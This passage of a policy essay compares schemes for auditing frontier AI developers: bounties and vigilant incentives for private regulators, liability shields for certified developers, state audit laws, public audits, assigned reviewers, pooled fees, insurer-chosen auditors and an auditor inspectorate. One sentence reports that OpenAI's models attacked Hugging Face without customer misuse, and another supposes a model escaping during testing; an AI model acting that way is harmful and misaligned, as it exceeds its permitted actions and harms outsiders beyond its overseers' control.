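The government pays a bounty only when a regulator finds something. This seems efficient, but it leaves a careful regulator with no income to cover its costs once it has made companies behave. A bigger bounty doesn't solve this. At $2 million, a careful regulator would make a profit of $0.2 million while companies were reckless, then lose $1 million once they became safe. Bova and colleagues add that bounties could tempt regulators to invent or exaggerate problems.

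Vigilant incentives pay regulators for deterrence, so a careful regulator keeps the payment and a careless one loses it, provided companies respond to how careful their regulator is. Bova and colleagues simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that tended to copy their more successful peers. Regulators ended up careless and companies stayed reckless under bounties, while many regulators became careful and far more companies were safe under vigilant incentives.

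The improvement was only partial, and the bottom row of the table shows why. If companies become safe out of habit, a careless regulator keeps the whole $1.2 million because there are no unsafe companies for it to miss. Regulators then cut back on oversight, and some companies eventually notice and start taking risks again.

The model also assumes that the government discovers every reckless company a regulator misses. If it discovered only half of them, a careless regulator could expect to keep half the payment, and the government would have to offer more than $2 million to make careful work more profitable than careless work. If it discovered only a tenth, the figure would rise to more than $10 million. Bova and colleagues accept that vigilant incentives need a government that can monitor AI companies independently.

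They also compare this arrangement with a government that regulates companies directly and is equally good at catching them. Direct regulation deters recklessness more reliably, but it also slows companies when speed is worth the risk in the model. In those cases, private regulators tend to stop investing because they can't change how the companies behave and so can't count on keeping the payment.

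That advantage depends on what "worth the risk" means. The basic model counts only gains and losses to the companies. When Bova and colleagues add large harms to outsiders, excessive regulation becomes a minor concern and bigger payments are justified. They discuss bribery and collusion but don't model them. If a developer would secretly pay $5 million for a lenient review, an incentive of $1.2 million won't stop the bribe.

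The bonus in the Gujarat experiment differed from both schemes by rewarding auditors for accurate reports, whether or not a plant was polluting. Rewarding accuracy is probably better than either scheme where somebody can repeat the measurement.

### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Ball would make certification voluntary and encourage developers to seek it by shielding certified ones from lawsuits over other people's misuse of their models. To be certified, a developer would have to meet a private body's published standards and pass an audit every year. The protection wouldn't cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it wouldn't affect other laws, such as those on consumer protection or civil rights.

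He supports this by comparing AI to other technologies that everyone uses. The victims of a telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and he thinks AI will be just as basic to the economy. A developer can hardly foresee everything people might do with a general-purpose model. Lawsuits also tend to target whoever has the most money, who may not be the most at fault. By most estimates, he says, victims receive only about half of what courts award, and the rest goes to lawyers and administrative costs.

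The main objection is that his shield removes a reason to be careful, which is the opposite of what Catalini and colleagues recommend. Suppose a developer expects $30 million a year in misuse claims, and a $5 million safeguard would halve that. Without the shield, the developer would clearly buy the safeguard. With it, the developer will do so only if the private body requires it, customers want it, or the developer fears a finding of gross negligence. If the private body is lax, victims lose both the safeguard and the compensation.

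Ball suggests weaker versions that would meet part of this objection. The shield could apply only up to a certain amount of damage, such as $500 million. Or courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless victims proved otherwise. He expects some companies would then decline to join.

Whether a developer joins depends on how much the shield is worth to it. If certification costs $1 million a year, a developer that expects $200,000 in misuse claims will probably stay out, while one that expects $30 million will join. Riskier firms were also more eager to buy TRUSTe's website seals, which made the seals misleading. Here, attracting riskier firms could be an advantage, because the products most open to misuse would get the most review, but only if the private body rejects some applicants.

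The government's main sanction against a lax private body is to revoke its licence. If that body had certified most of the leading developers, they would all lose the shield at once, so officials might hesitate, much as prosecutors did over KPMG. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and means it for serious misconduct, which leaves open what to do about a body that is merely careless.

The shield also gives developers no extra reason to review what they do internally, because Ball would keep them fully liable if a model escaped during testing and harmed someone. Keeping them liable seems right, since OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without any customer misusing them.

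To keep private bodies independent, he suggests requiring staff to sell their shares in AI companies, barring people who recently worked in the industry from boards, and limiting the share of staff who come from the industry. If a body had 20 experts and could take at most half from the industry, it would have to find at least ten elsewhere, which could be difficult because most people with experience in the field work for the developers.

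### A mandate, a credential and a register

American states have adopted different parts of these ideas. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. In California, SB 813 creates voluntary credentials and AB 1405 creates a mandatory register.

The Illinois law deals most directly with the problem that developers may not want enough review, since a developer can't save money by skipping an audit. New York's law on hiring software showed that a mandate can still produce few audits or poor ones. Testing auditors for competence and independence can keep out the worst candidates, but a developer that chooses among those who pass can still look for the most lenient.

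In any audit law, it also matters a great deal who sees the full report and who can discipline the auditor. If an auditor finds four serious weaknesses and the published summary mentions only one, an official who has read both can ask about the other three, but a customer who has read only the summary won't know they exist. A developer that is happy with a lenient report won't complain, so somebody else needs the power to obtain the auditor's records and penalise careless work.

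Voluntary credentials in California could help buyers choose a reviewer if weak reviewers can't easily get them. A register only lists who is in the business. That is useful for sending out warnings or removing someone guilty of fraud, but it does little to expose bad work unless somebody checks what the listed reviewers do. BF Borgers was a registered auditor throughout the years when its staff were allegedly copying old working papers.

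California also has cooling-off rules, which restrict moves between reviewers and the companies they review. These rules make it harder for a developer to reward a reviewer with a job, but they also temporarily shrink the pool of recruits. If 15 of the 40 people qualified for a post have left a developer in the past year, a one-year ban would leave 25 candidates. An executive order has since made the deadlines earlier, which should bring some protection sooner but gives reviewers less time to train staff.

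The voluntary White House accord relies on public pressure to make a company choose a demanding assessor.

Reviewers may soon have to satisfy several states at once. Hadfield and Clark's proposal would partly solve this by letting each government set its own goals but license the same private regulators. A company could then deal with one regulator in several places, even if the governments' goals differed. Ball also wants private bodies to work across state lines, though he would prefer a single federal law.

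### When governments do the checking themselves

A government can also keep some audits for its own staff. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine audit regimes to see when governments do this. Eight were American, covering fields such as aviation, medical software and company accounts, and the ninth was the EU's regime for online platforms.

They divided each audit into three stages: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. Public bodies did more of this work where failures could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were poorly understood, companies' claims were costly to verify and the information was sensitive. In aviation, officials take part in all three stages. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials mainly oversee the auditors.

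Public bodies also did more of the auditing themselves where a few companies dominated the industry, since there were fewer audits to carry out. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, which is a problem for regulatory markets because it makes competing private regulators hard to sustain, but it also makes direct public review more manageable.

The comparison by Stein and colleagues shows where governments audit, but it doesn't measure whether public audits prevented more harm. Nine cases are too few to separate the effects of several overlapping conditions. Political history also shaped who does what in each industry.

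For advanced AI, they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in tests for critical risks, such as biological weapons, that need access to a model's inner workings. Under public oversight, private firms could audit companies' governance, most of their security and their results on standard tests. This division fits the evidence that private reviewers are most useful where the criteria are clear and somebody can check their work.

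Stein and colleagues also roughly estimated how many officials this would take. They counted the staff who work on audits in other American regimes, then adjusted the numbers to the size of the US generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024.

| Regime | Public audit staff | Adjusted to the AI industry's size |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
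| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Financial securities | 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 |

They conclude from this that a large jurisdiction may need hundreds of people if AI proves as risky as aviation or nuclear power. The adjustment is crude, since it turns 40 nuclear specialists into at least 1,250, and the amount of auditing an industry needs may not grow with its revenue. The figure for company accounts also looks too low, perhaps because it leaves out the large staff of the PCAOB, which inspects auditors but is formally a private non-profit.

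By one estimate, a thorough test for a single threat could need up to a dozen auditors. Testing for ten threats at once could then take as many as 120, not counting the staff needed to check the work of private firms. In aviation and medical devices, 70 to 90 percent of audit staff are technical specialists.

A government might not need so many people forever. In several industries Stein and colleagues studied, including aviation and medical products, officials used their access to learn what a good audit involved. They could then write clearer standards and leave more of the work to private auditors. This suggests that direct public review could come first in a new field and help create the conditions for a private market.

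### Assigning reviewers and pooling their fees

The law can stop developers from choosing their own private reviewers. A public body could keep a list of qualified reviewers and assign one to each developer, as researchers did for polluting plants in Gujarat. The main benefit would be more truthful reports, because developers couldn't shop for a lenient reviewer or threaten to drop a strict one.

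Assignment works only if the developer has to admit the assigned reviewer, so the law would also need to give reviewers a right of access. The public body needs enough expertise to decide who is qualified, spot conflicts of interest and set a fee that covers careful work. It also has to re-check some of the results, because a reviewer with guaranteed work and a fixed fee can increase its profit by doing less.

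Random assignment suits factories better than frontier AI. Many laboratories can measure dust in a chimney, but an AI developer might need a reviewer who understands a particular kind of model training. If only three of the ten reviewers on a list have the right skills and one of them has a conflict of interest, the draw is between two. The public body could instead appoint the better of the two. Stein and colleagues expect that auditors who want another government appointment will care more about quality, but these auditors might also avoid findings that would embarrass the government.

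Assigning reviewers to firms also sacrifices some of the benefits Hadfield and Clark hope competition will bring. A reviewer who invents a cheaper test can't use it to attract clients if clients can't choose their reviewer. The public body could restore some of the incentive by giving more work to reviewers whose findings prove accurate.

With a pooled fund, the fund pays the reviewer instead of the developer under review. A levy of 0.05 percent on developers with combined annual revenue of $100 billion would raise $50 million a year, enough for up to 50 audits at the $1 million that Brundage and colleagues give as a minimum for their second level of assurance. Developers could not withhold a reviewer's fee or save money by refusing a review. A compulsory levy therefore helps keep reviewers honest and maintain demand for reviews, whereas a voluntary fund would shrink whenever a large contributor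 left.

Unlike most of these reforms, a fund can also add to the supply of experts. If it spent a fifth of its $50 million on training, it could pay $100,000 a year towards each of 100 trainees. Firms have little reason to train people whom others will hire, but a levy spreads the cost across the companies that benefit.

Somebody still has to decide which reviews to buy, and a fund that developers controlled could choose undemanding reviewers. The garment industry offers one way to avoid this. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2019) describes how European retailers set up the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in response to the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza factory in Bangladesh. A representative of the UN's International Labour Organization chairs the Accord's governing board, which includes union representatives, so people who speak for those at risk have a say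 in how it enforces safety standards.

The officials who run an AI fund would need to know which risks deserve the most money and whether a reviewer had delivered what it promised. They would need enough knowledge to be the kind of "intelligent customer" that Britain's nuclear regulator expects, but they wouldn't have to be able to run the tests themselves.

### Letting an insurer choose the auditor

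Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor at New York University, proposed a more market-based solution after the Enron scandal. Under financial statement insurance, a company would buy a policy that compensates investors if its accounts turn out to be false. The insurer, not the company, would choose and pay the auditor. The company would publish the amount of coverage and the premium, so investors could see how risky the insurer thought the accounts were.

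An AI developer could buy similar insurance for its customers that would pay out if a stated safety claim proved false. If the policy covers $100 million of losses, and a careful $1 million audit cuts the chance of a payout from 5 to 2 percent, the audit reduces the insurer's expected payout by $3 million. The insurer therefore has good reason to hire a careful auditor and not to rehire one who missed something expensive.

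Having an insurer choose the auditor directly addresses the client-pays problem, because the insurer loses money when the auditor is wrong. An insurer that hires auditors for many companies can also learn which ones are good, which a single client rarely can. Investors could also draw conclusions from the price of cover. If one developer paid four times as much as another for the same cover, customers would want to know why.

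As with liability insurance, though, the insurer would care only about the losses it covers. A policy that paid at most $100 million to customers would give it little reason to prevent $5 billion of damage to outsiders. A government could require higher limits and coverage of third parties, but insurers may refuse to offer such coverage for failures that could hit many clients at once.

Deciding when such a policy should pay is also harder. False accounts can eventually be corrected, and a fall in the share price gives a rough measure of what investors lost. But if a developer claims that its safeguards are "robust" and an attacker gets past them, the insurer can argue that no safeguard is perfect. Developers would have to make much more precise claims, such as that a monitoring system covers every internal use of a model.

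The state would need fewer AI specialists for Ronen's insurance idea than for the other reforms, because insurers would judge the technology. It would mostly need people to check that insurers could pay claims, set minimum terms and settle disputes. The courts or arbitrators handling those disputes would still have to understand technical evidence. The idea has remained largely a proposal even for company accounts, where losses are much easier to measure, so its value for AI is uncertain.

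### An inspectorate for AI auditors

Under the last option, developers would still choose and pay their auditors, but a public body would inspect the auditors' work, as the PCAOB does for audits of company accounts. Inspectors could read the auditor's notes from an audit of a developer's monitoring system and repeat some of the tests. If they found that the auditor had accepted the developer's word on a key point, they could order more work, impose a fine or stop the auditor from taking new clients.

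Inspecting reviewers' work raises the chance that somebody will discover a false or careless report. It also helps buyers replace bad reviewers, if the results are public and other reviewers are available. An inspectorate can also share lessons between auditors, so that the others learn quickly from a fault at one testing contractor.

A public body that inspects auditors would need the power to obtain evidence from developers as well as auditors. Otherwise, an auditor could blame a gap in its work on confidential records that inspectors weren't allowed to see. The body would also need stable funding that neither group could withhold, and some protection from a government that wanted fewer unwelcome findings, since a compulsory fee hasn't protected the PCAOB from political pressure.

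The size of the market affects how well inspection would work. If five firms each did ten audits a year, an inspectorate that re-examined a fifth of the audits would have ten cases, few enough for a small team to study in depth. But if one of the five firms did poor work, inspectors might be as reluctant to ban it as regulators are to ban one of the Big Four.

Staffing is the hardest requirement to meet. An inspector has to recognise what a skilled auditor overlooked, and usually only someone who has done audits can do that. If the profession has 300 such people and the inspectorate hires 30, private reviewers lose a tenth of their potential workforce. Higher public salaries would make recruitment easier but wouldn't create more experts in the short run. To add to the supply, the inspectorate would have to train newcomers itself or require the audit firms it oversees to do so.
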